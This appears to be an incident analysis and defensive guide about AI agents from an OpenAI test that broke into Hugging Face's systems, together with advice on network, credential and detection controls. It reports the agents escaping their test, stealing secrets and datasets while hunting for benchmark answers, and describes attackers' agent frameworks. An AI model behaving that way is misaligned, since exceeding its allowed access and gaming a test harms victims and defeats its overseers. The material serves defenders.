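*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) warns that the figure of five datasets is easy to misread, because it covers only customers' content and not the whole intrusion. Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agents still read one secret that contained 136 keys. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how well the credentials were protected.

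The finding about bulk copying also covers only the database. It can be true alongside OpenAI's timeline, which describes "large-scale exfiltration" from Hugging Face's cloud environment on 13 July, including encrypted data and the full history of one repository. The finding may reassure customers, but Hugging Face would still have to assume that outsiders had seen company code and any secrets in that repository's history.

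The damage was limited partly because of how the agents behaved. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's timeline of the intrusion, says the agents made all their destructive requests to the cloud in a mode that only simulates the result. They did make some real changes, creating pods and altering a repository. But they were looking for test answers, and an intruder who wanted to delete models or demand a ransom would have had many of the same permissions.

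On 16 July, Hugging Face advised all its users to rotate their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This was a sensible precaution because the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers. It was essential for the owners of the 14 exposed tokens, which anyone else could also have copied because they had been public before the attack.

### A correct alert with too low a priority

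Hugging Face's monitoring uses language models to sort security alerts and pick out those that deserve attention. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this system revealed the intrusion by connecting several signals from different sources. According to ZenML, however, the system rated their severity incorrectly and did not alert the staff on duty, so the company lost time.

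noze gives a different explanation, that the system failed to connect the signals while the attack was going on. This conflicts with Hugging Face's notice, which credits the connection of signals with revealing the attack. ZenML's version fits the notice better. It also points to a different repair, because a company with this problem needs to change when an alert wakes somebody up, not how it collects alerts.

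The agents took the first secrets early on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut them off on the Monday, about 58 hours later. That period includes the time before the first alert, the delay before anyone acted on it and the response itself. Once the security team was involved, it found that the agents had entered through the dataset loader, disabled the loader and cut off internal network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

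Elastic lists signs that could reveal a similar attack: a dataset worker starting a command shell, its service account requesting tokens for other accounts or reading many secrets, or someone using a machine's cloud credentials from an unfamiliar network. These signs are useful because code inside a worker acts under the worker's identity, so its requests may look normal in a log that records only who made them. Elastic tested its product by replaying the attack with invented data based on public reports. That is weaker evidence than a test on Hugging Face's actual logs, which contained thousands of failed attempts alongside the site's normal activity.

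In response, Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised nodes and, as a precaution, its core clusters. It also replaced credentials for clusters the agents had not directly entered.

### Forensics after the hosted models refused

Hugging Face had to find out which of about 17,600 actions had succeeded and which credentials they had exposed. It considered this impractical to do by hand, so it used language models. The first ones it tried ran on their providers' servers and refused much of the work.

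This happened because an investigator has to show a model the attacker's command to have it explained, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one. Hugging Face did not name the models at first. According to Forlini, they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so no provider could block the investigators' requests. Hugging Face wrote that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

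Running the model in-house also kept the evidence within Hugging Face. The logs contained credentials, some of which might still have worked, and sending the logs to an outside provider would have created another copy that Hugging Face didn't control. This was a realistic concern, since Dragos revealed in November that prompts had been stolen from inference providers.

GLM-5.2 was most useful for identifying the stolen secrets. The agents had encrypted much of what they took, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the investigators eventually recovered, according to noze. With the model's help, the investigators worked out the encryption and found the rest. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials from the first search, three-quarters of the stolen credentials it later identified could have stayed valid. It had already decided to rotate secrets more widely,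 as it announced on 16 July, and this protected it against that risk.

The logs also contained a lot of misleading material. SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, describes agents' monologues and test code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. An investigator who took all of it literally would have reported attacks that never happened. Other oddities helped identify the attacker as an automated system. Elastic notes that the agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilful steps with malformed commands, and searched for terms from the benchmark.

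A language model can make mistakes with such evidence too, so its output needs checking against another source. Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base, and compared them with records from its own workers and other systems. The comparison supports its reconstruction of the agents' actions but cannot show that the list is complete, and Hugging Face describes the total as the actions it was "able to recover".

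Hugging Face concluded that, before an incident, defenders should choose and test a model they can run themselves. It stressed that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It observed that the attacker was not bound by any usage policy, but on 16 July it did not know whether the agents ran on a hosted model with bypassed safeguards or on an open-weight model. They actually ran on models inside OpenAI, which had reduced the safeguards for the test.

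OpenAI (2026) afterwards admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. This could help with the next incident, but a company that applies during an attack may have to wait. SANS Institute makes the same objection: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." A small company would struggle to follow this advice in full, because a model as large as GLM-5.2 needs expensive hardware. It could at least find out in advance which models it can afford to run and whether they can interpret an attacker's commands.

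### How matching credentials joined two investigations

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it did not know who was responsible, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account the agents had been using on an outside storage service. OpenAI told Hugging Face so that it could replace them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in.

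The shared key was strong evidence of a connection, because a long random key is very unlikely to appear in two unrelated investigations. It was not conclusive, since two thieves could have copied the same key. Hugging Face then reported that its own evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. An unrelated thief would probably not have left both traces.

The exchange helped with the repair as well as with finding the culprit. Hugging Face had confirmed rotating two of the credentials that OpenAI found, so it is unclear whether any of the others still worked a week after Hugging Face had cut off the agents. A stolen key in someone else's files can show a victim what it has missed, so an outsider who finds one should report it at once, even before knowing where it came from.

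### Corrections and remaining differences

Both companies revised their accounts as they learned more. Dubach traced several of the changes through dated edits to Hugging Face's timeline.

| Subject | Earlier account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| First attack on the dataset loader | It ran code (Hugging Face, 16 July) | It only disclosed files (Hugging Face, 27 July, and OpenAI) |
| The five datasets | They contained solutions to the tests (Hugging Face, 27 July) | Their names and files suggest a connection with the tests (Hugging Face, 30 July) |
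| The outside machine used as a base | A sandbox on another provider's infrastructure (Hugging Face, 27 July) | An application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open (Hugging Face, 29 July) |
| The second OpenAI model | A "pre-release model" (OpenAI, 21 July) | A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (OpenAI, 28 July) |

Modal said the customer's application was designed to let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. Like the exposed Ray dashboards, it accepted work from anyone who could reach it. The agents' code stayed inside that customer's container, so Modal's other customers had no reason to replace their credentials.

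OpenAI and Hugging Face still describe the stolen test material differently. In its July statement, OpenAI wrote that the agents had obtained solutions directly from Hugging Face's "production database". Hugging Face reported access to five datasets and, separately, to the database of its dataset service, where the only customer data it found were search records. OpenAI's August report describes private archives and rows from datasets, which fits Hugging Face's account better. "Production database" was probably a loose description of the hub's storage.

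OpenAI's July statement was also misleading about how the company learned of the attack. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the August report, the alert that began the investigation came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and concerned other activity inside OpenAI that was not part of the attack. OpenAI found the link itself, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion a week earlier without OpenAI's help.

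Accounts also differ on whether the agents changed the source code. According to noze, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits or branches (separate working versions of the code). OpenAI reports that the agents changed a private repository on a branch that was later deleted. Dubach's wording, that no unauthorised change "shipped", is the safer reading because it is compatible with both accounts.

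Few outsiders have checked OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts of the intrusion. Both companies hired outside security specialists but published their own accounts. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and they concentrated on how the agents worked together. Their analysis is therefore of limited use for confirming what Hugging Face lost. The fact that the two companies agree on the main steps of the intrusion is better evidence, because each had records the other lacked and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate what its agents had done.

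Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier on Security asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the main US law against computer intrusion. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack.

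## Which controls would have stopped these attacks

No single control would have stopped all seven attacks. A private network would have kept outsiders from reaching the open Ray dashboards, but it would not have blocked the malicious datasets, because Hugging Face's workers opened datasets from anyone with an account. Operators therefore need several controls, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past others.

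### Logins and private networks

A login requires users to identify themselves before a service acts on their requests. A private network blocks connections from outside machines, usually with a firewall that admits only the company's own addresses and staff using its VPN. Either control would have stopped both Ray campaigns, because the attackers sent jobs to dashboards that accepted them from anyone. Either would also have protected the MLflow servers that attackers targeted in August, although operators relying on a login would have needed to change the default password.

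A firewall in front of a gateway can block attackers even when the gateway's own login check is faulty. LiteLLM's check could mistake a protected function for a public page, so an attacker might not have needed a key. Customers have to reach the gateway, so its operator cannot close it completely. But Microsoft advises operators to keep management interfaces off the internet, which would have blocked outsiders from the function that ran commands. It is unclear whether this would have helped NEAR AI, which has not said which part of SGLang contained the flaw. If it was in the code that handles ordinary requests, any customer could still have reached it.

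The service must also check what each user may do. LiteLLM's preview accepted any valid key, even one meant for a single chat model. In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, Vehent (2026) lists strict checks of this kind among the main defences against attackers using ARTEX, an open-source framework whose AI agents carry out a whole penetration test. Vehent cites Korean reports on breaches at seven financial institutions, where attackers changed the identifiers in otherwise ordinary requests and received other people's records.

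Logins and private networks do not stop an attack that someone inside brings in. A developer's browser could pass an attacker's jobs to a private Ray cluster, and companies downloaded the poisoned LiteLLM releases themselves. At Hugging Face, the agents found a VPN key and used it to join the private network. A second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, protects staff accounts, but most of the credentials stolen in these cases belonged to programs, which cannot operate a physical key.

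Both controls also add some inconvenience, because staff need VPN accounts and automated jobs need tokens. Larkfield could no longer let the law firm watch its training run on an open MLflow server, and would have to create an account for the firm or send it the results.

### Patching and the MONAI Label flaw

Installing a patched version removes a known flaw from a service that has to stay open. The operator has to test the new version, restart the service and sometimes change other software that depends on it. The time available for this varies widely.

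| Flaw | Starting point | Attack | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy, image links | Public in April 2026 | On a decoy server | Less than 13 hours |
| MLflow, webhooks | Public on 2 August 2026 | 17 August | 15 days |
| LiteLLM, command preview | Advisory on 25 April 2026 | Confirmed by CISA on 8 June | At most 44 days |
| Ray, browser attack | Advisory on 26 November 2025 | Confirmed by CISA on 17 August 2026 | At most 264 days |
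| MONAI Label, file uploads | Source code repaired on 19 October 2026 | 8 to 10 September | About 40 days before the repair |

CISA's dates show when it listed each flaw, and the attacks may have begun much earlier. The MLflow interval depends on what counts as disclosure, and was only hours if counted from the CVE entry. The table also leaves out flaws with no known exploitation, including most of SGLang's in 2026, so it makes the average flaw look more dangerous than it is. But an operator cannot know in advance which flaws attackers will choose, and even the three-day deadline CISA set for Ray would have been too long for LMDeploy.

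AI agents may shorten these intervals. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that one attack framework exploited already patched flaws without human input. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and agents reduce the skilled work needed to exploit it.

Patching could not have protected the first victims of the flaw in MONAI Label, a server that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to find the flaw and take full control of a university's server. They ran the agents with Cairn, an open-source framework for automated penetration testing. Amazon reconstructed the attack after finding the hackers' control panel on the internet without a password.

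MONAI Label built the path for each uploaded file from its storage folder's name and an identifier in the request, but did not check that the path stayed inside that folder. Because the server also required no login by default, outsiders could write files elsewhere on the machine. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026), the campaign lasted about 48 hours from 8 September. The AI agents took about 11 minutes to find the flaw and write files to the server. In a later session they planted a file that ran when the server started a training job, which gave them full control.

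A person had chosen the targets and told the agents to get command access, but the agents chose the methods. At two other universities, the agents failed to guess the passwords of a database and a GPU server. The operator later gave them access to a second university's network that ran MONAI Label. Amazon believes the attackers had broken into it in the same way but has not confirmed this.

The developers fixed the source code on 19 October, but on 21 November the newest version users could install was still 0.8.5, which dates from 2024 and contains the flaw. The CVE entry appeared only that week, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 23 November, 76 days after the campaign began. An operator who had installed every release would still have had a vulnerable server throughout that time.

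Closing the server to outside networks or turning on its login would have kept these attackers out, even without a fix to the software. Running MONAI Label under a limited account would have reduced the damage, because it writes files with the permissions of the account it runs under. On the university's server, the attackers' code ran as root, the account with full control of the machine.

### Isolating the programs that open outside files

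Isolation separates a program that opens untrusted files from anything valuable. A container gives the program its own view of files and processes but shares the operating system kernel with other containers. A virtual machine runs a separate operating system and is harder to break out of, but it usually starts more slowly and uses more memory. In the strictest arrangement, the operator processes each file in a new worker that has no cloud role or service-account token, then deletes the worker.

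Keeping production credentials off the workers would have stopped the agents from finding them there. Both flaws in Hugging Face's dataset loader would have remained, so the agents could still have read a worker's files and run commands on it. The worker still needs the user's data file, and another service can give it a link that opens only that file and expires after a few minutes.

The same method could have helped in two of the LiteLLM cases. LiteLLM could have tested tools in a container that held none of the gateway's keys. If its developers had run the Trivy scanner in a separate job without a publishing token, the altered scanner would have had much less to steal.

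Isolation helps less when the isolated program has to process the valuable data. NEAR AI's engine, for example, had to read customers' requests even inside its TEE. Starting a fresh engine for each request is not practical because loading a large model takes too long. A badly configured container may also provide little isolation, as in the Kestra case, where it had access to Docker's controls.

For Larkfield, the easiest improvement would be to put the document worker in its own namespace and remove its service-account token. Another service would then have to start the training jobs, which would add engineering and maintenance work. The worker's output would still need careful handling, because hostile content in the law firm's documents could survive the conversion.

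### Fewer permissions for each service account

If each service account can do only what its program needs, an attacker who takes over the program gets less. Hugging Face's shared cluster credential and the owner's GitHub token in LiteLLM's agent system let attackers go far beyond the systems where they found those credentials.

Narrow permissions limit what an intruder can reach from a compromised program, but they cannot protect what the program itself needs. Microsoft recommends limiting a gateway's database account to the objects it requires. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the attacker copied the gateway's records of models and virtual keys, which the gateway had to read to do its job. A limited account would have protected other data in the database but would not have prevented that theft.

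In Kubernetes, operators also have to restrict permission to create pods, since it gives access to the namespace's secrets.

The main difficulty is finding out which permissions each program needs. An operator can record which permissions a service uses over several weeks and remove the rest, but this may break a task that runs only once a quarter. This is one reason small companies give every machine the same role. Larkfield would do best to start with the roles that can read all customers' data or create workloads, rather than perfecting every role at once.

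### A secret store instead of environment variables

Programs normally pass their environment variables to any program they start, so a command shell that an attacker opens through a gateway may receive the provider keys stored in those variables. With a managed secret store, the gateway instead authenticates to a separate service, requests a key and holds it in memory. The store can record each request, and staff can replace a key in one place.

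A credential store protects better against flaws that only let outsiders read files than against code execution. If Hugging Face had kept its production credentials in one, the agents' first theft, in which they only read files, would not have exposed them. The theft might still have exposed the pod's service-account token, and a thief who could reach the cluster's interface or the store might have used that token to request the credentials.

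In the LiteLLM case, the attacker's code could still have obtained keys through the gateway, but the store's records would have shown the owner which keys the gateway had requested and therefore which to replace.

A store also adds a dependency, since programs that need a key may not start if the store is unavailable. Many programs need changes before they can use a store, and their operators have to protect the identity the programs use to access it.

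### Limits on outgoing connections

Most servers can contact any address on the internet by default, but few need to. Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those to the model providers and other services that a gateway uses. It also recommends sending permitted traffic through a firewall that checks the destination's name.

Restricting outbound connections to approved destinations could have helped a lot in the LiteLLM gateway case. The attacker's program sent keys to an unfamiliar server, downloaded more software and contacted the attacker repeatedly. Because the program had several ways to send data, blocking the destination would have been a stronger defence than removing one download tool from the machine. The same restriction could have cut off the miners in the Ray attacks from their mining pools. It would have been less reliable against the malware downloads,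 because the attackers stored the malware on GitLab and GitHub, which many companies need to allow.

Operators should restrict connections inside the company too. NEAR AI's attacker got from an inference server to an old chat product, which the server would not normally need to contact. A worker that opens documents should have no route to the database, and ordinary pods should not be able to reach the cloud's metadata service.

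Limiting outgoing connections does not stop data from leaving in the reply to an attacker's own request. MLflow returned credentials in the result of a webhook test, and Hugging Face's workers returned theirs in a dataset preview. Such limits are also hard to apply to programs that have to fetch files from anywhere. Larkfield could split that work between a worker that downloads files but never opens them and another that opens them but has no internet access.

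The list of permitted addresses also needs constant maintenance, because a provider may change its address or a training job may need a new library. If adding an address takes a week, staff will be tempted to permit everything. An internal copy of the packages that staff use most would reduce the number of requests to add addresses.

### Signals worth joining

Detection depends on records of what programs do and which systems they contact. Microsoft warns that a single unusual event may be ordinary administrative work and recommends looking for several related events.

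| Event | Innocent explanation | Stronger evidence of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| A model server or gateway starts a command shell | An engineer is looking for a fault | The shell then reads secrets |
| An application's own files change | Staff have installed an update | No update was due, and the server then contacts a new address |
| A service account receives many refusals | Someone has set its permissions incorrectly | The account tries many kinds of secrets within minutes |
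| A server's processors are unusually busy | Customers are sending more requests | The server has also contacted a mining pool |

Suppose one of Larkfield's servers starts a shell 20 times a week, reads secrets 30 times and contacts a new address 50 times, all for legitimate reasons. A separate alarm for each event would produce 100 false alarms a week. A week contains 1,008 ten-minute periods. If the events are unrelated and each falls in a different period from others of its kind, a shell and a new address will occur in the same period about once a week, and all three events about once in 34 weeks. An alarm that requires all three is therefore much easier to take seriously.

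In practice, the three events are not independent. An engineer installing an update may cause all of them within a few minutes, so planned maintenance has to be marked in the records. An alarm that requires all three will also miss an attacker who causes only two, so an unexplained shell on a gateway should still get some attention.

The MLflow theft would not have triggered the three-event alarm, because MLflow started no other program. Planted keys like those in Dragos's prompts can also help. Larkfield could easily put a worthless key next to its real ones and set an alarm to go off if anyone uses it.

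A correct alert also has to reach someone with the authority to act, which did not happen in time at Hugging Face. Proper night and weekend cover is expensive for a small company. The records have to survive the attack too, so CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) advises keeping them in a separate, protected system.

### What the speed of AI agents changes

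Google's assessment of AI-run intrusions changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. In September its analysts had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used on real targets, according to SiliconANGLE. The analysts presumably did not count the agents that attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports Google's finding that attackers with AI agents compromised a cloud resource, then planned and carried out a mass theft of credentials, in under six hours.

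By 30 October, Google was offering guidance on how to respond. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's security firm Mandiant, describes "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks. It presents recent attacks as part of a shift the group had noted in September, with attackers moving from asking a chatbot for help to having agents do the work.

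CISA reported on 30 November that it had responded to many such incidents in the United States, but did not give a number. It found that the frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more routes into each one, but do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit. This agrees with Hugging Face's view that a capable human could have used the same weaknesses.

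Obscure servers used to be fairly safe from close attention because skilled attackers had little time for them. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems thinks cheap agents remove this protection. They can examine a small company's forgotten websites and old source code as thoroughly as a person would examine a bank's. Roth adds that an alert may take seconds, but deciding to shut down a working system may take an hour. Roth recommends reducing what attackers can reach to the minimum that people need for their jobs.

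The recorded times support this, but human responders could still have helped. In the MONAI Label attack, someone responding after an hour would have been too late to stop the agents writing files, but might have stopped them taking full control, which they did only in a later session. At Hugging Face, the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from running code in one pod to administrative access across several clusters. Someone who had received the first alert and could act on it would have had a real chance to limit the damage.

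Fast attacks make closed networks, narrow permissions and limits on outgoing connections more important, because these controls work before anyone reads an alert. They also strengthen the case for automatic responses. CISA recommends naming people who may carry out containment steps that the organisation has approved and tested in advance. Larkfield could let its monitoring system disconnect a document worker automatically, since a false alarm would only delay some previews. Disconnecting the gateway would interrupt every customer, so Larkfield might still want a person to make that decision within minutes.

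Experts disagree about how easy these attacks are to notice. Zorz reports the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the tools currently give up stealth for speed. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Amazon executives think attackers can move quickly and still blend in, although the tools leave recognisable traces. Both views can be right, because thousands of failed attempts are conspicuous but a request made with a valid stolen key may look normal. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) therefore recommends both stronger identity controls and real-time monitoring of behaviour. Mandiant sells help with both, but the Hugging Face case supports the advice.

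Defenders cannot rely on AI companies to block the attackers' access to models. According to Vehent, the ARTEX campaigns used mid-range open-weight models, which attackers can run on their own machines without an account that a provider could close.

### How long a stolen credential works

Suppose an attacker controls one of Larkfield's nodes for 48 hours. The node's cloud credentials last one hour, but any program on the node can fetch new ones, so the attacker can keep fetching them until Larkfield regains control. Credentials fetched just before then work for one more hour, so access lasts up to 49 hours. If the node instead holds a permanent key, and Larkfield revokes it 10 days after removing the attacker, access lasts 48 + 240 = 288 hours.

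| What the attacker copies | When it stops working | Longest access |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour credentials | One hour after eviction | 49 hours |
| A permanent key | When Larkfield revokes it, 10 days after eviction | 288 hours |
| The same permanent key | When Larkfield revokes it, one hour after eviction | 49 hours |
| The key that signs one-hour tokens | When Larkfield's services stop accepting it, 10 days after eviction | 288 hours |

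Short-lived credentials protect Larkfield if it is slow to revoke keys or does not know that someone has copied them, but they do little about the 48 hours that the attacker spends on the node. Reducing their lifetime from one hour to 15 minutes would shorten the attacker's access by only 45 minutes. Finding the attacker after 6 hours instead of 48 would shorten it from 49 hours to 7. Even 7 hours may be too long, since a thief with a broad cloud role could copy all of Larkfield's storage in less than five.

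Programs that use short-lived credentials also need a reliable way to renew them, and a fault in the renewal service can stop all of these programs within the hour.

An attacker who steals the signing key can get around the one-hour token lifetime by making a new token every hour from any computer. Larkfield's services could refuse tokens with unusually long lifetimes, but the attacker's one-hour tokens would look valid.

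Larkfield has to generate a new signing key and make every service that checks tokens stop accepting the old one, because the attacker can get back in through any service that still accepts it. In a planned replacement, a company usually accepts both keys for a while so that genuine tokens can expire normally. After a theft, that overlap also lets forged tokens work, so Larkfield should reject the old key at once, even though all its users would have to log in again.

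Larkfield could reduce this risk by keeping the signing key in dedicated hardware or a cloud service that signs tokens but never releases the key. An attacker on a node with permission to request signatures could still obtain tokens, but only until evicted. If Larkfield's services also refused tokens older than an hour, the longest access would again be 49 hours. Signing tokens this way adds a request each time Larkfield issues one, and users could not get new tokens if the signing service failed.

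### Eviction before rotation

Eviction means removing the attacker from the affected systems. An operator usually disconnects a compromised machine, rebuilds it from a clean copy, and deletes any accounts, login keys and scheduled tasks the attacker added. In the LiteLLM gateway case, the attacker added a login key to a service account, and changing that account's password would not have removed the key.

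If the operator rotates credentials while an attacker still controls the machine, the attacker can copy the new ones too, because the program running there needs them to keep working. The altered RAGFlow application in Microsoft's investigation would have sent the attacker any replacement key. The operator might then stop looking, believing the theft was over.

The owner should revoke some credentials at once, without waiting to evict the attacker. A thief can use a copied provider key from anywhere, so disconnecting the gateway does not stop the spending. A publishing token that could put malicious code on thousands of machines also works from anywhere, as does a cloud key that someone is using to copy customers' files. Revoking these early gives the attacker nothing new, as long as the replacements do not go to a machine that the attacker may still control.

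Suppose a thief is spending Larkfield's money with a provider key stolen from its gateway. Larkfield can revoke the key immediately, though its customers will lose access to that provider's models. To restore service, it can start a clean gateway on another machine, with the flaw fixed and outsiders blocked, and give the new key only to that gateway. It can then examine the old machine, which should stay disconnected. CISA advises practising how to preserve disks and memory, because rebuilding a machine too soon can destroy the evidence of which secrets the attacker took.

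Revoking one key can also warn an attacker that the owner has noticed. If the attacker holds several credentials and is not causing immediate harm, the owner may do better to spend an hour preparing, then disconnect the machines and revoke all the credentials together. Trivy's maintainers did not replace all their credentials at the same time after the February theft, and TeamPCP kept its access.

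The last step is to try each old credential and confirm that the service refuses it. LiteLLM's staff listed a leaked master key for cancellation in May, but the key still worked 136 days after the leak.
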